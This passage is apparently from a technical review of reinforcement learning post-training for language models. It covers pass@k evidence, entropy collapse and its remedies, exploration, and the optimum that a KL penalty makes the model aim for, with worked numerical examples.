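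The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k increased and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two strong trained models started almost 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind at large k.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and followed both measures during the run:

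| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Between the first and last rows, the model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 of 821 problems, while its accuracy on one attempt nearly tripled.

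The decline is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests when it says that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test. Most of these leads are less than a point, so they show that coverage did not fall in those runs, but not that it grew.

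The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

A loss of variety explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's solutions broadened what the model could solve. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k, as the theory would predict if those outputs included responses that the base model almost never produced.

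One reply is that such runs are too short. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL, a method for prolonged training, periodically resets the reference model, on the view that the KL penalty causes the usual stall after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference model, and argues that prolonged training leads to more diverse reasoning. Extra steps alone were not enough in its experiments, where extending one run with unchanged settings caused a sharp drop in performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

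The KL penalty can't explain the decline in the table, because Yue and colleagues removed it from that run. Their run ended after 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so it doesn't show whether coverage would have recovered later.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether outcome rewards can genuinely improve a base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite Wen and colleagues (2026) for the view that such rewards can. For the opposing view, they cite Karan and Du (2026), who matched or beat reinforcement learning without any training by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, which has had post-training for reasoning, with its base model on MATH-500, drawing 64 responses per problem from each. Post-training raised the chance of success on problems across most of the difficulty range, but both models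 failed every time on the hardest ones.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a pass rate of zero from a low one. A model with a pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of failing all 64. For runs of a few hundred steps on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence as a whole favours sharpening. It is much less informative about larger models and longer runs.

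### What pass@k can and cannot show

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross even if training is mostly an improvement. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The crossing reflects the loss on the second problem, which matters if someone plans to sample many answers or train further on that problem, but it doesn't mean the gain on the first is unimportant.

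Large values of k also reward guessing. A program that picks one of the thousand possible AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions for five out of six problems for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four out of six for the trained model. The results followed the same pattern on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Guessing alone therefore doesn't explain the base models' lead.

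The estimates are noisiest at the largest k. To estimate pass@k for one problem, Yue and colleagues draw n responses, count the c correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. At the right-hand end of each curve, k equals n, so a problem scores 1 if any response passed and 0 if none did. When k and n are both 256, a problem with a true pass rate of one in 256 has a 37% chance of counting as unsolved.

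Pass@k cannot distinguish a new ability from a very rare one at any finite k. If a model goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two, its pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 100%, but a critic can still say that the base model could already solve the problem. For someone setting up a run, this distinction matters less than how much sampling it takes to get the first success.

The word "sharpening" also covers two different changes. The first makes the policy's most likely answer even more likely, without using a checker. Squaring the toy policy's probabilities and rescaling them would do this, raising the wrong answer 398 from 50% to 73% and lowering the correct answer 408 from 25% to 18%. This works only where the base model already gives correct answers the highest probability. The second is reinforcement learning with a checker, which raised the probability of 408. It also selected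 among answers the policy could already give, but it needed the checker's scores.

### Active exploration on a real model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested active exploration in preference training on Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. For each prompt, their program samples 16 responses from the current policy and sends two for comparison.

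To choose the two responses, the program attaches 100 small networks to the reward model's last layer. Each starts from different random weights and predicts which response a person would prefer. The program picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. The networks add less than 5% to the model's size.

Disagreement between the networks is a better guide to choosing a pair than uncertainty about the outcome. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, one possible pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person's choice between them is close to 50/50, so it has almost a full bit of entropy, but it reveals almost nothing about what people want. The networks can all predict 50%, in which case their variance is zero. The program ranked a pair with the responses "positive" and "Neutral" higher. If half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the outcome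 is just as uncertain overall, but the person's choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary offline training on 200,000. Offline training collects all the comparisons from the initial model's responses before training the policy. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times.

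Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also updates the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, and it adds a small positive amount to each reinforcement signal, which prevented a collapse that the team saw in other online runs. Online updating did much better than offline training even without the special choice of pairs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, simulated the people making the comparisons. Asghari and colleagues project that the saving would reach a thousandfold at one million comparisons, but their projection extends the offline curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion.

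The method needs fewer comparisons because it draws more samples than it scores, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. But all 16 candidates still come from the current policy. If a good response appears once in a million samples, it will almost never be among them, and no rule for choosing pairs can select a response that wasn't sampled. A bonus for responses whose internal representations look unfamiliar has the same limitation at first, because it can only reward responses that the policy has sampled. It could gradually move the policy towards new kinds of responses, but it would also reward unfamiliar responses that are wrong.

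### Hints and partial solutions

A hint directly raises the probability of success. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If the prompt includes the first 15 steps, the model has to complete only five, and it succeeds once in 32 attempts. When it has learned to do those reliably, the program can remove another five steps from the hint, and so on until no hint remains. Each of the four stages starts at a pass rate of about 3%, so the first success takes about 32 attempts per stage, or 128 in total. The attempts add across stages instead of multiplying, which is also why process rewards are so effective in theory, but hints need only an outcome reward and one worked solution.

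Zhu and colleagues' method of replaying part of an earlier rollout follows this principle, but its openings come from the policy's own successes. If a prompt has no successes, the opening has to come from a person, a textbook or a stronger model. The calculation above also assumes that the model retains the later steps while it learns the earlier ones, and that it can continue from an opening it would not have written itself. Training has to finish on the original prompt with no opening supplied, because success from a supplied opening doesn't show that the model can start the solution alone.

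If a complete solution is available, a developer can also use it for supervised training, and results from training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs suggest that this can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Reinforcement learning can follow once the pass rate is high enough for ordinary groups of rollouts to contain successes. If nobody has a solution, the developer can look for easier prompts that need the same skills, or for a checker that can judge partial solutions.

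## Keeping the model's answers varied during training

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied. Each update makes rewarded answers more likely, so the next group of rollouts contains more of them and fewer alternatives. Those answers then receive most of the next rewards and become even more likely. Eventually, every rollout for a prompt gives the same answer, and the policy stops learning from it, even if the prompt started with a good pass rate.

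This is harmless on a prompt that the policy has solved, but it does harm where the policy has settled on a wrong answer. If the toy policy gave 398 a probability of 99% and the correct 408 only 1%, 92% of groups of eight would contain no correct rollout. All prompts share the same parameters, so training on some of them can also narrow the policy's answers to others. Narrowing that happens early and lasts is called entropy collapse.

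Training programs usually track average token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over every position in the rollouts. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of this entropy over a run. They also trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tool-use tasks, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while models whose first run had preserved entropy kept learning.

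### When an update lowers entropy

Rewarding an unlikely answer spreads probability out, and rewarding the most likely answer concentrates it. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, expressed this as a covariance. If an update changes the logit of each option v by a small amount Δz(v), the entropy changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

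When the logits of already likely options rise the most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For a basic policy gradient with one logit per option, the logit change Δz(v) is the learning rate times π(v)A(v), where A is the advantage.

In the toy policy, reinforcing the correct answer can raise or lower entropy. At the start, 408 has a probability of 25% and the wrong answer 398 has 50%. The rule predicts that the first update will raise entropy by 0.05 bits, and the exact increase is 0.04. Midway through training, 408 has 50% and 398 has 25%. The rule now predicts that the same kind of update will lower entropy by 0.12 bits, and the exact decrease is 0.14. The correct answer and the learning rate are the same in both cases, but 408 is now the policy's most likely answer.

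Language models usually start closer to the midway case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that Qwen3-4B-Base was consistently more confident in its correct rollouts than in its wrong ones. Entropy therefore falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group sum to zero.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) checked the covariance rule on 44 intervals between checkpoints from 11 runs. The rule gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of them, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. The calculation uses the changes in logits between checkpoints, so it confirms how those changes alter entropy but doesn't show what caused the logits to change.

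### Whether higher scores have to cost entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between average token entropy H and test score R during training:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, the score is 6% when entropy is 1 nat (1.44 bits), 27% at 0.5 nats and 40% at zero. On this account, a run uses up entropy as its score rises, so the score can't exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), summarises the finding as an entropy-linked ceiling on what the model can attain.

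Later experiments suggest that the curve describes runs in which entropy isn't controlled, and that developers can change the ceiling. Li and colleagues argue from their analysis that accuracy can improve while entropy stays level if the program selects which rollouts contribute to each update. Runs controlled this way kept improving after ordinary GRPO had stalled. Petrenko and colleagues found that a checkpoint's accuracy was related to the total entropy up to that point in the run. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end performed about equally well, which a curve based on current entropy alone would not predict.

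### Why a certain token carries no information about the outcome

Low entropy also limits how much a score can reveal about individual choices within a rollout. Suppose the policy has to choose between two methods partway through a solution. One leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the policy picks each method half the time, the choice carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the rollout will succeed. If it picks the better method 99% of the time, the choice carries only 0.025 bits, because the policy rarely tries the worse method and the scores show little of the difference between the two.

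He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, state the general limit. For a token o_t, the text before it s_t and the rollout's reward r,

$$I(o_t;\,r\mid s_t)\ \le\ H(o_t\mid s_t)$$

A token that the policy is certain to write has no entropy, so it carries no information about the outcome. This argument adapts work by Arumugam and colleagues (2021), who analysed credit assignment in reinforcement learning generally by measuring how much information an action carries about what follows. Entropy only sets an upper limit on this information, since a choice between two synonyms can have one bit of entropy and no effect on the outcome.

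He and colleagues tested the idea by restricting GRPO's updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to certain tokens, chosen by whether the rollout was correct and whether the token's entropy was above the group's average. Training only on the low-entropy tokens of correct rollouts helped at first, but the gains levelled off as entropy collapsed. It took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy as training on the high-entropy tokens of correct rollouts. On wrong rollouts, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones. The main comparison used one model and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

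### Sampling temperature and the upper clipping limit

Sampling at a higher temperature is the simplest way to get more varied rollouts. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. The late toy policy, which gives 408 a probability of 96%, would give it 74% at a temperature of 2. The share of uniform groups of eight would fall from 72% to 9%.

In a real model, temperature acts on every token, so a long response accumulates more mistakes as temperature rises. The program also has to treat the flattened distribution as the policy it is training, or correct for the difference, because otherwise the update would be computed for a different distribution from the one that produced the rollouts. Raising the temperature doesn't stop the underlying distribution from narrowing, since larger logits can cancel its effect. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a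 higher temperature recovered little of the lost pass@k.

*DAPO* keeps the update's lower clipping limit at 0.2 but raises the upper one to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can grow faster. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. After ten batches at the limit, its probability would be 11.8% instead of 6.2%.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability ratio stays within these limits, one batch can lower the entropy at a given position by at most 20% and raise it by at most 28%. Ten successive falls of 20% would still remove 89% of the entropy.

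Rounding in the training software can undo this effect. Many training programs round log-probabilities to the 16-bit bfloat16 format before computing the ratio. For a token with a probability of 1%, this can shift the ratio by about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues show that the rounding also biases ratios upwards on average. In their measurements, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, the opposite of what *DAPO* is designed to achieve. When they removed the rounding and trained in float16, a more precise format, a *DAPO* run on AppWorld went from entropy collapse to rapidly rising entropy. The average bias for a 1% token is only about 0.01%, so it may not explain the whole reversal, and the comparison changed both settings at once. Still, the result means that number formats, as well as the algorithm, can cause entropy collapse.

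The best result in that study came from plain REINFORCE in float16, with one update per batch and no clipping or entropy control. It brought Qwen3-32B to 79% on AppWorld's normal test and 71% on its harder one. Repeated updates on the same rollouts make entropy fall faster, so updating only once per batch slows the decline, but generation and training then have to take turns.

### Why a plain entropy bonus rewards useless tokens

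The classic way to keep a policy's outputs varied in reinforcement learning is to add its entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. This works in a game with ten possible moves, but a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them useless at any given point. Suppose the policy is certain of the next token and moves 1% of its probability elsewhere. Giving that 1% to one plausible alternative adds 0.08 bits of entropy. Spreading it evenly over the rest of the vocabulary adds 0.25 bits, so the entropy bonus is about three times larger for noise than for a sensible alternative.

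The damage grows with response length. If 0.1% of the probability at each position goes to tokens that ruin the solution, a response of 512 tokens avoids them all 60% of the time, and a response of 8,192 tokens does so 0.03% of the time. Real models can recover from some bad tokens, but *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in experiments that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several bonus sizes and length limits. On MATH, small bonuses helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus did harm at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to zero, at 512 tokens.

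TRE applies the entropy bonus only to plausible tokens. One version computes entropy over the two most likely tokens, and another over the smallest set of tokens that holds 99% of the probability. If that set contains only one token, the bonus is zero. Huang and colleagues report that TRE did better than both ordinary PPO and the standard entropy bonus on mathematics, Countdown and preference training.

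### Changing the updates on selected tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, use the covariance rule to find the tokens responsible for most of the fall in entropy. Both methods calculate how far each sampled token's log-probability and advantage are from their batch averages, then multiply the two differences. A large positive product means the update is making a likely token more likely or an unlikely token less likely. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a tiny fraction of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. Both methods leave the rest of the update unchanged.

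REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts every token's advantage instead:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(v) = A(v) - \beta\,\big(\log\pi(v) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)$$

The bar marks the policy's average log-probability at that position. This β is separate from the KL penalty's coefficient. With β = 0.1 at the toy policy's starting point, the correct answer, 408, goes from +0.75 to +0.77. The common wrong answer, 398, goes from −0.25 to −0.30, while the two rare wrong answers go from −0.25 to −0.16. The policy still learns which answer is correct, but rare alternatives lose less probability.

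A fixed β would be too weak at some stages and too strong at others, so the program adjusts it. It doubles β whenever entropy is below its initial level and halves β whenever entropy is above that level. If β reaches its minimum, it can change sign and push entropy down. ADAPO, from the same paper, adjusts the upper clipping limit in a similar way. The limit starts at 0.28, rises by 5% when entropy is too low and falls by 5% when entropy is too high, within a range of 0.2 to 0.32. Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the GRPO and DAPO runs they modified.

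### Setting a schedule for entropy

Entrocraft, a method from Li and colleagues, discards some rollouts without changing the objective. When entropy is below a target range, it omits rollouts with a positive advantage, so the policy learns only from its failures. When entropy is above the range, it omits those with a negative advantage. Within the range, it uses every rollout. Learning only from failures can still raise accuracy, because some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones.

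A constant target worked at first but became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then, the model answered most questions correctly, so the steps that raised entropy relied on very few wrong rollouts. Steadily lowering the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 during training worked best. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after 100,000 and 400,000 training samples.

| Method | MATH-500, 100K | MATH-500, 400K | AIME 2025, 100K | AIME 2025, 400K |
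|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with higher upper limit | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

The remedies made little difference to MATH-500 scores early in training and a larger one later. Clip-Cov reached 79.7% at 300,000 samples, then lost ground when its entropy exploded. In a separate benchmark comparison, a plain entropy bonus changed GRPO's average over three tests only from 47.2% to 47.0%, while Entrocraft raised it to 53.5%. Entrocraft helped less when added to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, raising the average from 47.4% to 49.8%.

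### Bonuses for rare answers

Token entropy counts different wordings of the same solution as variety. To reward variety in final answers instead, a training program can add a bonus that shrinks each time an answer recurs on a prompt, such as c/√n for an answer that has appeared n times. The bonus is most useful when every rollout is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 408, but seven rollouts answer 398 and one answers 418. The ordinary update is zero. With the bonus, 398 loses probability, and some of that probability can go to answers the group didn't contain, including 408.

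The bonus also makes 418 more likely, although 418 is wrong. Under GRPO, making c smaller doesn't reduce this side effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns any difference in reward into full-sized advantages, here +2.65 for 418 and −0.38 for each 398. A training program that uses such a bonus therefore has to skip the division or add the bonus after it. Counting answers suits problems with short, comparable answers. Two programs or proofs are almost never identical, so nearly every one would count as new.

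Petrenko and colleagues describe a related method by Andre He and colleagues (2025) that ranks the responses in a batch by probability and adds a reward based on rank. The method doesn't require counting answers, but a response can be improbable merely because of its wording.

### Objectives that give rare successes more weight

Standard training maximises the average pass rate, so a gain from 1% to 2% on one prompt counts the same as a gain from 90% to 91% on another. Training for pass@k, the chance of success within k attempts, multiplies the ordinary gradient on a prompt by k(1 − p)^(k−1). MaxRL, by Tajwar and colleagues (2026), maximises log p, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1/p. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, explain the link between the two:

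$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

MaxRL therefore trains for every number of attempts at once. With a group of N rollouts, its multiplier can be at most N.

| Pass rate p | Standard | Pass@8 | MaxRL with 8 rollouts | MaxRL in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2 |
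| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training for pass@8 gives almost no weight to a prompt once its pass rate is high, even if users will sample only one answer. MaxRL never gives a prompt less weight than standard training does. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, both objectives change only the size of each prompt's update, not its direction, so neither stops a common correct solution from displacing a rarer one to the same problem.

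Tail-Likelihood RL extends MaxRL to graded rewards between 0 and 1. For each possible threshold, the program shares one unit of credit among the rollouts that score above it. Suppose four rollouts score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, which gives them 0.05 each. The best rollout alone gets the credit for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.9, which brings its total weight to 0.75. That is 15 times the weight of each of the others, compared with 4.5 times under standard training. The program then subtracts the group's mean weight, as it would with rewards.

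Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that the method learned maze navigation from starting policies that succeeded 0.01% of the time, where standard objectives failed. On a task of making programs run faster, the method's best result in 1,024 attempts was a 7.7-fold speedup, while GRPO and a similar method ended up copying the input program. The method gives the same extra weight to wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake.

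### Reading the logs of one run

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a run that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. In version 1, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The run didn't crash, and the reward could look flat but acceptable. According to Verma, however, the rollouts in each group became alike and learning stalled.

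Versions 2 and 3 added a plain entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was small, but exploded when it was large, and the model produced incoherent text. No constant coefficient kept entropy stable, because the pressure towards collapse changed during the run. Version 4 replaced the bonus with a higher upper clipping limit. This only delayed the collapse, so entropy would have looked stable in a test of a few hundred steps.

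Version 5 kept the higher limit and added Clip-Cov on two in every 10,000 tokens. Entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. Verma first recorded that it had settled at 0.73, then corrected this when it had drifted towards 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750. Those gains match three and two questions on the 36-question tests Verma used for early evaluations, so they are well within the noise. In a larger evaluation, version 5 was still the best of the five versions.

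Verma treats falling entropy and disappearing differences within groups as two measurements of one failure. They often occur together, but a run that has solved its training problems shows both as well. Other logs can separate the possibilities:

| Log | Collapse | Training problems nearly all solved | Entropy explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | Falls early and stays low | Falls as accuracy rises | Rises |
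| Uniform groups | Many are entirely wrong | Almost all are entirely correct | A growing share are entirely wrong |
| Answers to a failed prompt | The same one or two each time | Several different ones | Many, with few repeats |
| Accuracy on new problems | Stalls well below the level of comparable runs | Levels off near its best | Falls |
| Response length | Often steady | Often steady | Often reaches the limit |

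The log of uniform groups is the most useful for telling collapse from success, provided the program counts all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. The fall in entropy alone would not have shown which had happened in version 1. A direct test is to add new prompts of medium difficulty. The policy will start learning again if it had only run out of unsolved problems, but will make little progress if it has collapsed.

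Sampling noise can produce any of these patterns for a while. If each batch has 64 groups and the true share of uniform groups is 50%, the measured share typically varies by about 6 percentage points from step to step, so detecting a trend requires averaging over many steps. Test scores are also noisy when the test has few questions. By Verma's figures, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

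A model's behaviour can change before its reward does. In a later series of search-agent runs, the number of searches per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when searches per question exceed 1.5 times their usual level, but bases that threshold on these runs alone.

Yu and colleagues describe a failure that entropy alone would not have explained. In their run of Clip-Cov on a 7B model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, although their results table gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint. Responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout failed, so most updates contained no difference in reward, and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on. Logs of response length and the share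 of answers the checker can read help diagnose this kind of failure.

### When average entropy misleads

Yu and colleagues argue from their experiments that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. They trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 with six methods on the same 8,000 problems. Ranking the methods by entropy did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its 7B model still answered 71.0% of MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

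Some of the mismatch is probably noise. Each method ran once, and three of the five tests have 40 problems or fewer. KL-Cov had the highest average for the 7B model largely because it solved five more of the 40 AMC problems than GRPO. The GTPO result is more reliable because it comes from 500 problems. Near-zero entropy reduced accuracy only slightly on the first attempt, but more over repeated attempts. GTPO had the lowest chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts at both model sizes. At 7B, its chance was 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO.

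Average entropy can also fall without any loss of useful variety. If p is the pass rate, it splits into

$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Wrong rollouts had higher token entropy than correct ones at all 12 endpoints the team compared. On questions with enough rollouts of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear at 10 of the 12. If wrong rollouts have an entropy of 0.6 and correct ones 0.3, raising the pass rate from 20% to 80% lowers average entropy from 0.54 to 0.36, even though neither kind of rollout has become less varied. A program that forces entropy back to its starting value would work against that improvement.

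Variety among correct solutions is closer to what a developer wants to keep. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies each model used. Trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's number. Models that kept more tended to solve more problems when given 64 attempts at each, though this comparison includes only five or six models of each size. The share kept was much less closely related to accuracy on a single attempt.

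Petrenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that runs with more total entropy reached higher accuracy. The relation was stronger on AppWorld, which required the model to find new ways of using tools, than on competition mathematics. They suggest that Qwen3 models had already trained heavily on such mathematics, so further training mostly sharpened existing solutions. This would explain why the two studies disagree, since Yu and colleagues tested only mathematics, but neither study varied only the model's familiarity with the task. A training program can log entropy separately for correct and wrong rollouts with almost no extra computation, because it already has the scores and token probabilities.

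## What the KL penalty makes the model aim for

The methods in the previous section keep a policy varied by changing its updates, whereas a KL penalty changes the objective. If the objective is the average reward alone, every policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. With a KL penalty of any size, exactly one distribution over responses is optimal, and it can be found with a short calculation.

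### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, multiply each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log Z + β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)). If we substitute that into the penalised objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

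$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\
&= \beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π\* gets the highest possible penalised reward, β log Z, and every other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from π\*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from π\*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

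For the toy policy at β = 1, the correct answer's weight is 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, the other weights are unchanged, and Z is 1.43. The optimum gives 408 a probability of 47.5%, 398 a probability of 35.0%, and the two rare answers 8.7% each. Its score is ln Z = 0.3574. The midway policy, which gave 408 a probability of 50%, scores 0.3267. The gap of 0.0307 equals the midway policy's divergence from the optimum.

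The formula gives π\*, the policy that maximises the objective, but a real run may never reach it. The network may be unable to represent π\*, and training stops after a limited number of steps.

### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

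Their derivation treats the exponential as the probability that a response counts as good, which requires rewards of zero or less. We can meet this requirement by subtracting 1 from 0/1 rewards, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum. A correct answer then counts as good with probability 1, and a wrong answer with probability e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 at β = 1. In the toy example, the prior probability of 408 is 0.25. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the response being good raises this to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.37) = 0.475, the figure found above. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. At β = 0.1, a wrong answer counts as good with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

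On this reading, training approximates the posterior by adjusting the weights until the policy is as close to it as possible, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should choose the target distribution separately from the method for approximating it, because either choice can go wrong on its own. They also note that training is optional. A program can draw responses from the unchanged base model and discard the unacceptable ones, much as SpannerSampling does.

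In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents built on models whose weights they can't access. Their program runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and a separate network estimates how much reward each unfinished attempt will go on to earn. At intervals, the program drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, so the surviving attempts come to resemble samples from the posterior. They report that the method beat prompting baselines on three agent benchmarks and that, with more computation per task, it overtook GRPO.

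The posterior here is a distribution over responses for someone who already knows the reward function R. The observer in the information proof, by contrast, did not know which answers were correct. Writing down π\* requires R, so the formula defines what a run should aim for but doesn't help anyone find R.

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the divergence accounts for the success of penalised training, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. Their evidence comes from tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and avoiding offensive text, where the developer also wants fluency and variety. Their claim fits mathematics less well, since many training programs for reasoning now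 omit the penalty and still make large gains in accuracy. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

### How far a right-or-wrong reward moves the optimum

When every reward is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. If the reference model's pass rate on a prompt is p, the optimum's pass rate p\* satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

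The penalty's coefficient thus sets the same multiplier on the odds of success for every prompt. The table shows the result for a prompt that the reference model solves 1% of the time and for one that it solves once in a million attempts.

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Optimum's pass rate from 1% | KL from reference, bits, from 1% | Optimum's pass rate from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
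| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 3.0 | 0.015% |
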